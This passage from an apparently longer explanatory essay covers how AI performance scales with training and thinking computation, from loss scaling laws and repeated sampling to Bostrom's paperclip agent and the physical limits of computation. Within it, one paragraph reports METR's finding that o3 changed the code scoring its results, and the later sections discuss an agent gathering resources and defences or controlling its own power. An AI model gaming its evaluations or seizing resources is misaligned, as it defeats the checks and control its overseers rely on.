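A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of 0.

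In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of text and the computation used in training. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-millionfold range. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a minimum:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

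N is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the irreducible error, an estimate of the text's Shannon entropy. The other two terms are avoidable error, one from too small a network and the other from too little training text.

Training a language model with N adjustable numbers on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase N and D by about the same factor. The table starts from their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

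| Training computation compared with Chinchilla | Avoidable error | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| 100 | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.062 | 1.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 1.72 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation halves the avoidable error, so performance approaches a ceiling, as the curve 1 − 1/C does, but much more slowly. The amount of training text matters as much as the amount of computation. With 1.4 trillion tokens of text, even an infinitely large network would have a predicted loss of 1.85.

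Nobody knows the exact minimum loss. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to the same experiments and estimated a minimum of about 1.82, which would make the loss of 1.81 in the second row impossible.

A language model may keep becoming more useful even though its predictions can improve only up to a limit. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains an approach by Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu that measures how much text a model can write before an ideal judge can tell it from human writing. Each token gives the judge evidence in proportion to the model's avoidable error, which is its loss above the minimum possible, so halving that error doubles the length. The length grows without limit as the loss approaches its minimum.

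Liu used the scaling formula to estimate that a model able to produce human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates their computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Liu's forecast failed largely because a paper can be correct and useful even if it can be distinguished from human writing. Developers had also improved models in ways the formula leaves out.

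### Where the measurements stand in 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that prediction is the source of most of what AI models can do. He published the losses of OpenAI's models, which he calls log-perplexity, on a part of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training. The figures are therefore not comparable with those for Chinchilla. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The middle column converts each into the typical probability that the model gave to the right token.

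| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | a future model, from which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

These small differences add up over a long text. The model at 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about three million times as high as GPT-4 does.

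Progress has also become faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. The newer rate cannot last, because it would take log-perplexity from 0.76 to zero in about five years, and no model can predict every token of new code with certainty.

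The chart plots losses by date, so the recent fall could come from larger computers, better methods or better data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as evidence that longer training still helps, but would like to see the losses plotted against the computation used. For earlier models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that added computation had contributed more than better algorithms, though both had contributed a lot.

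The shape of the curve may also be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and that OpenAI acknowledges its test dataset is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the loss per token can rise even if a model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz doubts that such effects explain the acceleration, and they do seem too small to account for a sevenfold change in the rate.

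Nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's dataset either. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), Pachocki expects that small reductions in loss could bring large gains in intelligence as models approach that entropy, which is the lowest possible loss. If he is right, the practical benefits of further training could keep growing even as the loss levels off.

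### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December 2026, and it also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

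Anthropic compared OpenAI's losses with its own index of overall capability. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢*, a column on a Chinese finance site, gives the figures:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140 and its Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, though their losses are almost the same. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

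Kaplan had two further objections to Pachocki's proposal that companies use loss to set limits on AI development. A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing goals nobody intended.

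Open-weight models, whose trained networks are public, allow a rough estimate of how much progress the loss doesn't measure. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models from different dates. Among models with the same loss, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight reasoning models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models. Mowshowitz thinks nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after the first stage of training, because GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4.

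### Letting a model think for longer

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, so it has to write more tokens to do more calculation on a hard question. Each step it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can work through a long calculation that it could not do all at once. Pachocki notes that working in steps improves answers without lowering perplexity.

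Reinforcement learning made long reasoning much more effective. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned from problems whose answers a program could check. During training, its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its solutions grew much longer. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a sudden jump in performance on three of four measures, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. One of the four measures is a mathematics index and another consists mostly of software tasks, and answers in both fields are easy to check.

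A cleaner way to test thinking time is to keep the model fixed, as Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues did in January 2025 with s1, a 32-billion-parameter model. Whenever the model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, their program removed the marker and added the word "Wait". This raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a difference of only two questions on the 30-question exam. The gains then levelled off, partly because the model began to repeat itself.

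OpenAI's o3 gained more from a much larger increase in computation. In December 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize tested it on 100 puzzles with coloured grids. It solved 75.7% when it sampled 6 answers to each puzzle and 87.5% when it sampled 1,024, which took 172 times as much computation. It gained about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase. The gain looks larger when measured by errors, because the share of unsolved puzzles fell by nearly half.

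A simple calculation shows why repeated review can stop helping. Suppose that each time a language model reviews its answer, it corrects a wrong one with probability 10% and changes a right one to a wrong one with probability 5%. Over many reviews, accuracy approaches 10/(10 + 5), or about 67%, regardless of where it started. A model that starts at 40% therefore improves, but one that starts at 80% gets worse. If the model never changed a right answer to a wrong one, accuracy would approach 100%.

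### Trying many times

Instead of writing one long solution, a model can write many separate ones. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, known as coverage, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% after 1,000 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000. More attempts don't help if the chance is zero, which may be the case when the model has learned a false fact or lacks an idea that the solution requires.

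Real collections of problems mix easy and hard ones, so their average coverage follows a different curve. The table compares three collections. In the last one, the problems' probabilities of success are spread evenly across the powers of ten from one in a million to certainty.

| Attempts | Every problem has p = 0.001 | p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | p spread evenly across powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
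| 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 7% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 91% | 21% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.9% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.99% | 71% |

The middle collection gives 1 − 1/(k + 1), which is almost the curve 1 − 1/C. The last gives the logarithmic curve, in which each tenfold increase in attempts solves another 17% of the problems until few remain. The returns from repeated attempts can therefore shrink quickly or slowly, depending on how the problems vary in difficulty.

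*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a set of real software faults, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. This is about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts, as in the last column, although the exact match is a coincidence. Coverage often followed a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts.

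Repeated sampling also helps show what reinforcement learning changes. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts, often hundreds, the original models solved more problems. Training seemed to make solutions that the original model could already find more likely, while making some rare ones even rarer. A month later, researchers at NVIDIA challenged this with a model they had trained for longer on more varied tasks. It solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt, so training can sometimes raise the chance of success per attempt from about zero.

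### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt gives a correct answer, but a user still has to identify that answer. For software faults, Brown and colleagues could run tests to see which repair worked. For competition mathematics, they tried taking the most common answer and using a second model to score the solutions. When the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but even with the selection method that gained most, the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

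The accuracy of voting levels off because more votes only make it more certain which answer the model gives most often. If 30% of the model's attempts give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong answer, a vote over 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce the wrong one.

A checking program can do much better, but its error rate sets another limit. Suppose that it accepts every right answer and a share f of wrong ones, and that the user keeps the first answer it accepts. The chance that this answer is right is

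p / (p + (1 − p)f).

More attempts make the checker more likely to accept an answer, but only a better checker or a better model makes that answer more likely to be right. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being right and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, an accepted answer is right only 9% of the time. If the checker wrongly accepts only one bad answer in a million, this rises to 99.9%.

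Search checks a solution before it is complete. The program writes several possible next steps, scores them, continues from the best ones and repeats. In work presented in 2025, Charlie Snell and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, using a trained model as the scorer. On fairly hard problems, search beat choosing the best of several complete solutions. On the very hardest, no method made much progress. On easy problems, more search eventually lowered accuracy, because it found wrong steps that the scorer rated highly.

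### When more computation makes answers worse

Generating more answers raises the chance of getting a rare correct one, but it also raises the chance of getting a rare bad one that the scorer rates highly. Suppose that the quality of an answer is a random number between 0 and 1, and that a scorer measures it exactly, except that one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score. The table shows what happens when a program picks the highest-scoring answer.

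| Answers compared | Chance of picking a worthless answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | almost 0 |

The average score rises in every row, but true quality peaks at about 30 answers. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same rise and fall in true quality in a 2022 experiment. They used a large model's scores as the measure of true quality, trained smaller models to imitate its judgements, and selected answers by the smaller models' scores. With enough selection, the large model's scores for the selected answers began to fall. Increasing the size of the imitating models delayed this but did not prevent it.

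By 2025 models were exploiting flaws in how they were scored, even when no one sampled thousands of answers. That June the evaluation group METR reported that o3 had done so in 39 of 128 attempts at AI research tasks, for instance by changing the code that measured its results. o3 could read the whole scoring program in these tasks. On a broader set of tasks, most of which hid the program, the rate was below 1%. A model can use extra thinking to find such loopholes as well as to do the work.

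Longer reasoning can reduce accuracy even when the scoring is sound. In work presented in 2025, Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues showed models strings of letters that followed hidden rules and asked whether new strings followed them too. People do this better by intuition than by trying to state the rules. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length, was up to 36 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly.

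In July 2025 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues varied how long the same models reasoned. On simple counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers, the Claude models they tested became more distracted the longer they reasoned. When models had to predict students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led some to rely less on hours of study and more on factors that only seemed relevant. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this, so the extra computation had done harm mainly where the model lacked information to guide its reasoning.

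### Proofs found by AI

The strongest current evidence that longer thinking helps comes from mathematics, partly because a proof assistant can check every step. On 16 October 2026, Anthropic's internal model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm, a result that nobody had found in 27 years. It used 14 million output tokens, or roughly ten million words, and had no human input.

OpenAI's release of 6 October allows a better estimate of the success rate. Its model attempted about 4,000 open problems, and the release contained results on 372 of them, including the Unique Games Conjecture. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) notes that this is under 10% of the problems, but he also calls it more progress in theoretical computer science than in the previous three decades combined. Leech and colleagues report full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%, so the model fully solved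 about 6% of the problems it attempted.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most intensive public service. Leech and colleagues convert this to very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, a range that includes Anthropic's 14 million.

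The average excludes failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost $100 to $1,000, the total was $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem with a result. Failed attempts may have cost more than successful ones, because a model can stop as soon as it finds a proof. Even so, $11,000 is far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

A success rate of 9.3% does not show what ten times the computation would achieve. Suppose the model made one attempt at each problem. If every problem had a 9.3% chance of success, ten attempts at each would solve 62% of them and 50 attempts would solve 99%. If instead the model was certain to solve 9.3% of the problems and could not solve the rest, further attempts would solve nothing new. The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. To find out where, we would need success rates at several amounts of computation, which OpenAI's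 announcement does not give. The choice of problems also matters, since Leech and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a success rate of 45%.

At least one result suggests that extra computation can help with the hardest problems. The model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have a real part of at most 7/8. The full hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved the following month, puts the real part at exactly 1/2. OpenAI says the 7/8 result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation.

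This result also shows how much work a reliable check saves. The paper is 199 pages, but its formal statement in Lean takes nine lines. A mathematician only has to confirm that those nine lines express the intended claim, because Lean checks the rest. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, 42% of the problems had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, so checking still mattered after the model had finished.

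### Tasks without a reliable check

Longer thinking usually helps less when neither the model nor the user can easily recognise a good answer. In work presented in 2025, Zayne Sprague and colleagues combined results from more than 100 papers on asking models to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by an average of about 14 percentage points on symbolic reasoning and 12 on mathematics, but by less than one point on tasks outside mathematics, symbolic reasoning and logic. Most of the models tested had not gone through the reinforcement learning that makes long reasoning effective, so newer models may gain more.

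Automatic checks can also miss much of what people want. In August 2025, METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real software projects. Its work passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases, but METR's reviewers found that none of the passing work was ready to use. It lacked documentation or tests of its own, or the code was poorly organised. Today's models are much stronger, but they could not have used the same tests to determine which of two working solutions was easier to maintain. Running the agent 1,000 times would have produced more code that passed, but a person would still have had to read it.

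Finding out whether a business plan or a new law works may take years and happen only once. A model can write 10,000 plans in a day, but a company can try only a few. Asking another model to choose among them helps as far as that model's judgement is sound. Beyond that point, the company would learn more from testing one plan on a few customers than from generating another 10,000.

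## An agent with a finite goal: when more thinking stops paying

A company that uses AI to write business plans stops generating them at some point and tests one, because it has other uses for its money. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagined an agent without that reason to stop, because its only goal is to make 32 paperclips and it has already made them.

### Checking the paperclips forever

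The agent cannot be certain that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, or a paperclip may not meet the specification. It can use spare resources to test its work, correct any mistake, and test again. Each test helps much less than the one before, but the agent maximizes expected utility, which is the average value it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. It will keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests unless some other action has a higher expected utility. It could then use up everything within its reach on a goal that takes only a few metres of wire.

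The argument rests on four premises:

- Utility is bounded. The agent gets the maximum if there really are 32 paperclips, and extra ones are worth nothing. All it can still improve is its chance of having reached the maximum.
- That chance never reaches 100%.
- Further tests can still find mistakes, and the agent can still correct them.
- The resources used for testing cost the agent nothing that it values.

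The third premise is easy to overlook. If every test relies on the same faulty camera, the thousandth test repeats the mistake of the first, and the payoff curve flattens. Testing is also useless if the agent can no longer repair anything. If the goal is to have 32 paperclips at noon today, no test after noon can change the result.

The fourth premise is false for nearly everyone. A person who has counted 32 paperclips twice stops counting, because the time a third count would take could be better used for something else.

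### The value of computation

In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good defined rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", as quoted in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later defined the value of a single computation. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), this value is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs that computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computation involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

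Suppose that a goal is worth 1,000,000, that the probability of error after C units of computation is 0.01/C, and that each unit costs 1. The expected payoff is

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.01/C) − C = 1,000,000 − 10,000/C − C.

| Computation C | Probability of error | Expected loss from error | Cost of computation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
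| 100 | 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 |

The agent should stop at C = 100. The hundredth unit reduces the expected loss from error by about 1.01, slightly more than the unit costs, and the next would reduce it by only 0.99. In general, if the goal is worth V and each unit costs k, the best stopping point is √(0.01 × V/k). A goal worth 100 times as much therefore justifies only ten times as much computation, or C = 1,000. Dividing k by 100 also moves the stopping point to C = 1,000, and it reduces the total loss from 200 to 20. Reducing the cost to zero could save this agent at most 200, or 0.02% of what the goal is worth.

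If computation is free, the formula gives no stopping point. After a million units, one more unit is still worth about 0.00000001, so an agent with no better option will use it.

When the agent should stop depends heavily on how quickly computation reduces its probability of error. If that probability starts at 1% and each unit of computation halves it, the agent should stop after 13 units, or after 19 if the goal is worth 100 times as much.

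Intelligence can use more resources than its benefits justify. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock. It then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

### Free information and free thinking

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it decides. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) explains the proof and finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

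In the orchard example from the weather section, protection costs $1,000 and frost would destroy $10,000 of fruit. If the chance of frost is 8%, the grower leaves the trees unprotected and expects to lose $800. Suppose a free thermometer reading has a one-in-four chance of raising the probability of frost to 20%, and otherwise lowers it to 4%. After a cold reading the grower pays $1,000 for protection, and after a mild one the grower accepts an expected loss of $400. The reading therefore reduces the grower's expected cost from $800 to $550, so it is worth $250.

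Torsell explains that the gain is strictly positive unless the same actions are best whatever the observation shows. Even then the reading does no harm, because the grower can ignore it.

Running a program with an unknown result is much like making an observation, which suggests that free computation should never hurt either. But Good's proof doesn't cover this case, because it uses ordinary probability theory, which doesn't allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation, such as a digit of pi. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, solve this problem by letting an agent assign nonzero probabilities to mathematical impossibilities, such as a composite number being prime. The agent can then be uncertain about what a program will output and how long it will take.

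Their example is a safe that contains a secret worth $1 million and has a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, so the usual calculation gives this information no value. But it cuts the possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million. At one try per second, opening the safe would take at most about 12 days instead of about 35,000 years. Once the calculation includes the computation needed to open the safe, the 20 digits are clearly valuable, and so is a faster way of trying combinations.

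The guarantee that thinking does no harm when it is free has several exceptions. One is that thinking takes time. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that would choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would run out of time and lose every game.

Another exception is faulty reasoning. Good's proof assumes that the agent draws the correct conclusion from what it learns and then chooses the best action. The language models that became less accurate when they reasoned for longer did not meet this condition.

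Other agents may also react to how much someone knows. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines someone choosing between a black box and a white box, who can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the chooser to look, or $2 in the white box if she did not. The weather is irrelevant, but people who look usually leave with $1, while those who don't look usually leave with $2.

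A more familiar case comes from game theory, where giving both players more memory can leave both worse off. In the prisoners' dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If perfectly rational players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, they will both betray in the last round, since neither can be punished later. The same reasoning then applies to round 99, and so on back to the first. Players whose memory is too small to count to 100 cannot follow this plan. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that players with limited memory can sustain almost complete cooperation, as long as their number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

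None of these exceptions applies to Bostrom's agent if it reasons perfectly, has no deadline and is alone. For that agent, another free test does no harm, and it has positive value whenever it might lead to a repair.

### The best program for a given machine

Calculating the value of each computation also takes an agent time. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that choosing computations optimally is intractable, and that deciding how long to spend on the choice would need a further level of reasoning, and so on. In practice, programs often use a short-sighted rule that considers only the immediate gain from the next computation. Such programs have outperformed ones that don't reason about their own computation. But the rule can make a program stop too early. If changing the grower's decision would take two cold readings, the rule gives a single reading no value,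 so the grower never takes one.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the endless levels by asking which program a designer should choose. Their standard, bounded optimality, requires the program with the highest expected utility of all those a given machine can run. The designer compares programs along with their decisions about when to stop, so those decisions need no separate justification. By this standard, a chess program on a small computer can be optimal even if it often misses the best move.

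They illustrate this with three ways of making a decision. One takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine then uses the best result it has finished. Running the slowest method alone is worth only 0.21 on average, because the deadline usually arrives before it finishes. Running the 2-second method and then the 5-second one is worth 0.25 on average, the most this machine can achieve.

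The best program changes if the machine becomes faster:

| Speed of machine | Best expected value | One program that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2-second method, then 5-second method |
| 2 | 0.455 | 7-second method alone |
| 10 | 0.651 | 7-second method alone |
| 100 | 0.695 | 7-second method alone |

On a machine k times as fast as the original, the slowest method is worth 0.7 − 0.49/k. This curve has the same shape as 1 − 1/C, but it levels off at 0.7 instead of 1. The designer would need a better method to get past 0.7.

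Extra speed can also make up for not knowing the deadline. A program can run a method suited to a deadline of one second, then methods suited to two, four and eight seconds, and so on. Russell and Subramanian showed that in this simple setting, if a signal marks when time is up, such a program on a machine four times as fast can match any program designed for the actual kind of deadline.

Bounded optimality would not by itself stop the paperclip agent. If the agent's utility function doesn't penalize using resources and there is no deadline, the best program for its machine may keep checking forever.

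### Goals that can be satisfied and goals that grow

Having 32 paperclips is a satiable goal, since any beyond the 32nd don't count toward it, while making as many paperclips as possible is insatiable, because more wire always allows more paperclips.

An agent with an insatiable goal may still gain only a limited amount from more computation. Suppose an agent has enough wire for R paperclips and wastes a fraction 0.01/C of it after C units of planning. It cannot make more than R paperclips, however long it plans. But more planning is worthwhile when it has more wire. If each unit of planning means making one fewer paperclip, the agent should plan for 100 units when it has wire for a million paperclips and for 1,000 units when it has wire for 100 million. Computation can bring much larger gains if it helps the agent find more wire. Bostrom concludes that an agent with fairly unbounded goals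 would value extra intelligence very highly if it could use that intelligence to control vast resources.

For a few goals, the computation itself is what the agent values. Bostrom mentions an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi indefinitely. The number of digits it can calculate grows almost in proportion to its computation, so this agent always has something useful to do.

Bostrom's paperclip case is surprising because a goal that can be fully satisfied could still lead to the same demand for resources. The simplest objection is that most agents have several goals, and a computer checking paperclips cannot also work on something else. An agent with even one other use for its resources should stop when checking becomes worth less than that use.

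Checking may also be dangerous. Suppose each unit carries a one-in-a-trillion risk of ruining the paperclips, perhaps because a computer catches fire. If the error probability after C units is 0.01/C, the agent should stop after 100,000 units. This stopping point doesn't depend on how much the goal is worth, because the expected benefit of checking and the expected loss from an accident grow equally with the goal's value. The objection works well against endless testing but less well against gathering resources, since an agent at risk from accidents or opponents has a reason to build backups and defences. Bostrom lists both among the uses for extra resources.

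A third objection is that an agent can simply settle for good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, simulated an agent that inspects options in random order and decides, partly by chance, whether each is acceptable. There were a million options, whose values were the squares of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a fixed threshold instead of a random one, the average search is easy to calculate:

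| Lowest acceptable value | Options inspected |
|---|---|
| 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 100 |
| 0.998 | 1,000 |
| the highest of all | 1,000,000 to be certain |

With ten million options distributed the same way, only the last row would change. Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent can tell that an option is good enough by looking at that option alone, but must inspect every option to confirm that one is the best.

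A paperclip agent that settled for 99.9% certainty would have no reason to continue after reaching it. But satisficing does not rule out extreme plans. If the agent considered a plan that used a whole planet before it considered a modest one, it could accept the first plan, which would meet the threshold.

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's later book, suggests that aversion to risk, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil would also make large investments less attractive. In the discussion, one reader argued that limits on money and energy rule out such agents in practice: "No one would pay the electricity bill for such an indecisive maximizer." Another objected that human minds settle for good enough because evolution made them messy, and that a designer could still give a machine a single quantity to maximize. Refusing to pay for electricity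 would stop an agent that depends on its owner for power, but not one that controls its own supply.

Today's software agents can waste computation for a simpler reason. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) lists runaway resource use among their recurring failures. Operating systems limit how much computation a program may use, but they can't represent its goal or how much it would gain by continuing. An agent can therefore keep running without any calculation of whether another step is worthwhile.

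### What physics allows

Computation is never completely free. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much energy would cost about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ dollars.

Even at that tiny price, an agent that cares about money would eventually stop computing. If its goal is worth $1 million and each unit of computation erases one bit, the earlier formula gives a stopping point of about 10¹⁶ units. A computer that erased 10¹⁸ bits per second would get there in a hundredth of a second. But an agent that cares only about 32 paperclips does not mind using energy, so a minimum energy requirement only limits how many tests it can run before the energy runs out.

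Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can avoid much of this erasure. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can proceed in reversible steps. The computer can then retrace those steps to clear its memory without erasing anything. This takes extra time or memory, and correcting errors still requires some erasure.

Speed and memory have limits too. In 2000 Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, which would require turning all of its mass into usable energy. If it occupied one litre, it could store about 10³¹ bits. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second could become ten times faster about 33 times before reaching that speed limit.

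An agent could build more computers. Bostrom argues that a single self-replicating probe could begin settling a large part of the observable universe, so gathering more resources might be worthwhile even if they were only slightly useful. But the agent couldn't add computers forever, because the accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually carry everything else out of reach. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's estimate that the resources within reach could support at least about 10⁸⁵ operations.

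On the logarithmic curve, 10⁸⁵ operations bring the payoff to 85. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second reaches a payoff of 25 within a year. Although the curve has no upper bound, going from that year of computation to 10⁸⁵ operations would only slightly more than triple the payoff. For the paperclip agent, 10⁸⁵ units of computation would reduce the probability of error to 10⁻⁸⁷.

### Waiting for a colder universe

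Landauer's limit falls with temperature, so an agent might get more computation from the same energy by waiting. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković developed this idea in 2016 as a possible explanation of why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. Space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and over more than a trillion years it will become about 10³⁰ times colder. A civilisation trying to maximise its computation might therefore gather resources and then lie dormant, or aestivate, as some animals do in summer. Sandberg and his colleagues estimated that waiting could allow it to perform up to 10³⁰ times as much computation.

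Whether waiting is worth the risk depends on how the payoff grows with the amount of computation. Suppose an agent can perform 10⁸⁵ operations now or 10¹¹⁵ later, and gets nothing if it is destroyed while it waits.

| Payoff from C operations | Now | Later | Chance of survival that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10⁸⁵ | 10¹¹⁵ | above 10⁻³⁰ |
| log₁₀ C | 85 | 115 | above 74% |
| 1 − 1/C | 1 − 10⁻⁸⁵ | 1 − 10⁻¹¹⁵ | above about 1 − 10⁻⁸⁵ |

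The hypothesis therefore holds only if civilisations have goals that grow nearly in proportion to computation, or are very confident of surviving. An agent with a goal that can be fully satisfied would have almost nothing to gain by waiting.

In 2019 Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that the physical argument is also mistaken. It works only if a computer must dispose of the disorder it creates by releasing heat into the cold background of space. But a computer can also transfer disorder to any physical system that is not yet as disordered as it could be. A blank memory, for example, can absorb one bit of disorder for each bit the computer erases, whatever the temperature. The universe now contains vast reserves of such systems, and waiting does not increase the number of bits they can absorb. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would have good reason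 to start collecting them at once, because stars use up some of these reserves as they burn.

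## AI that designs better AI: does difficulty limit self-improvement?

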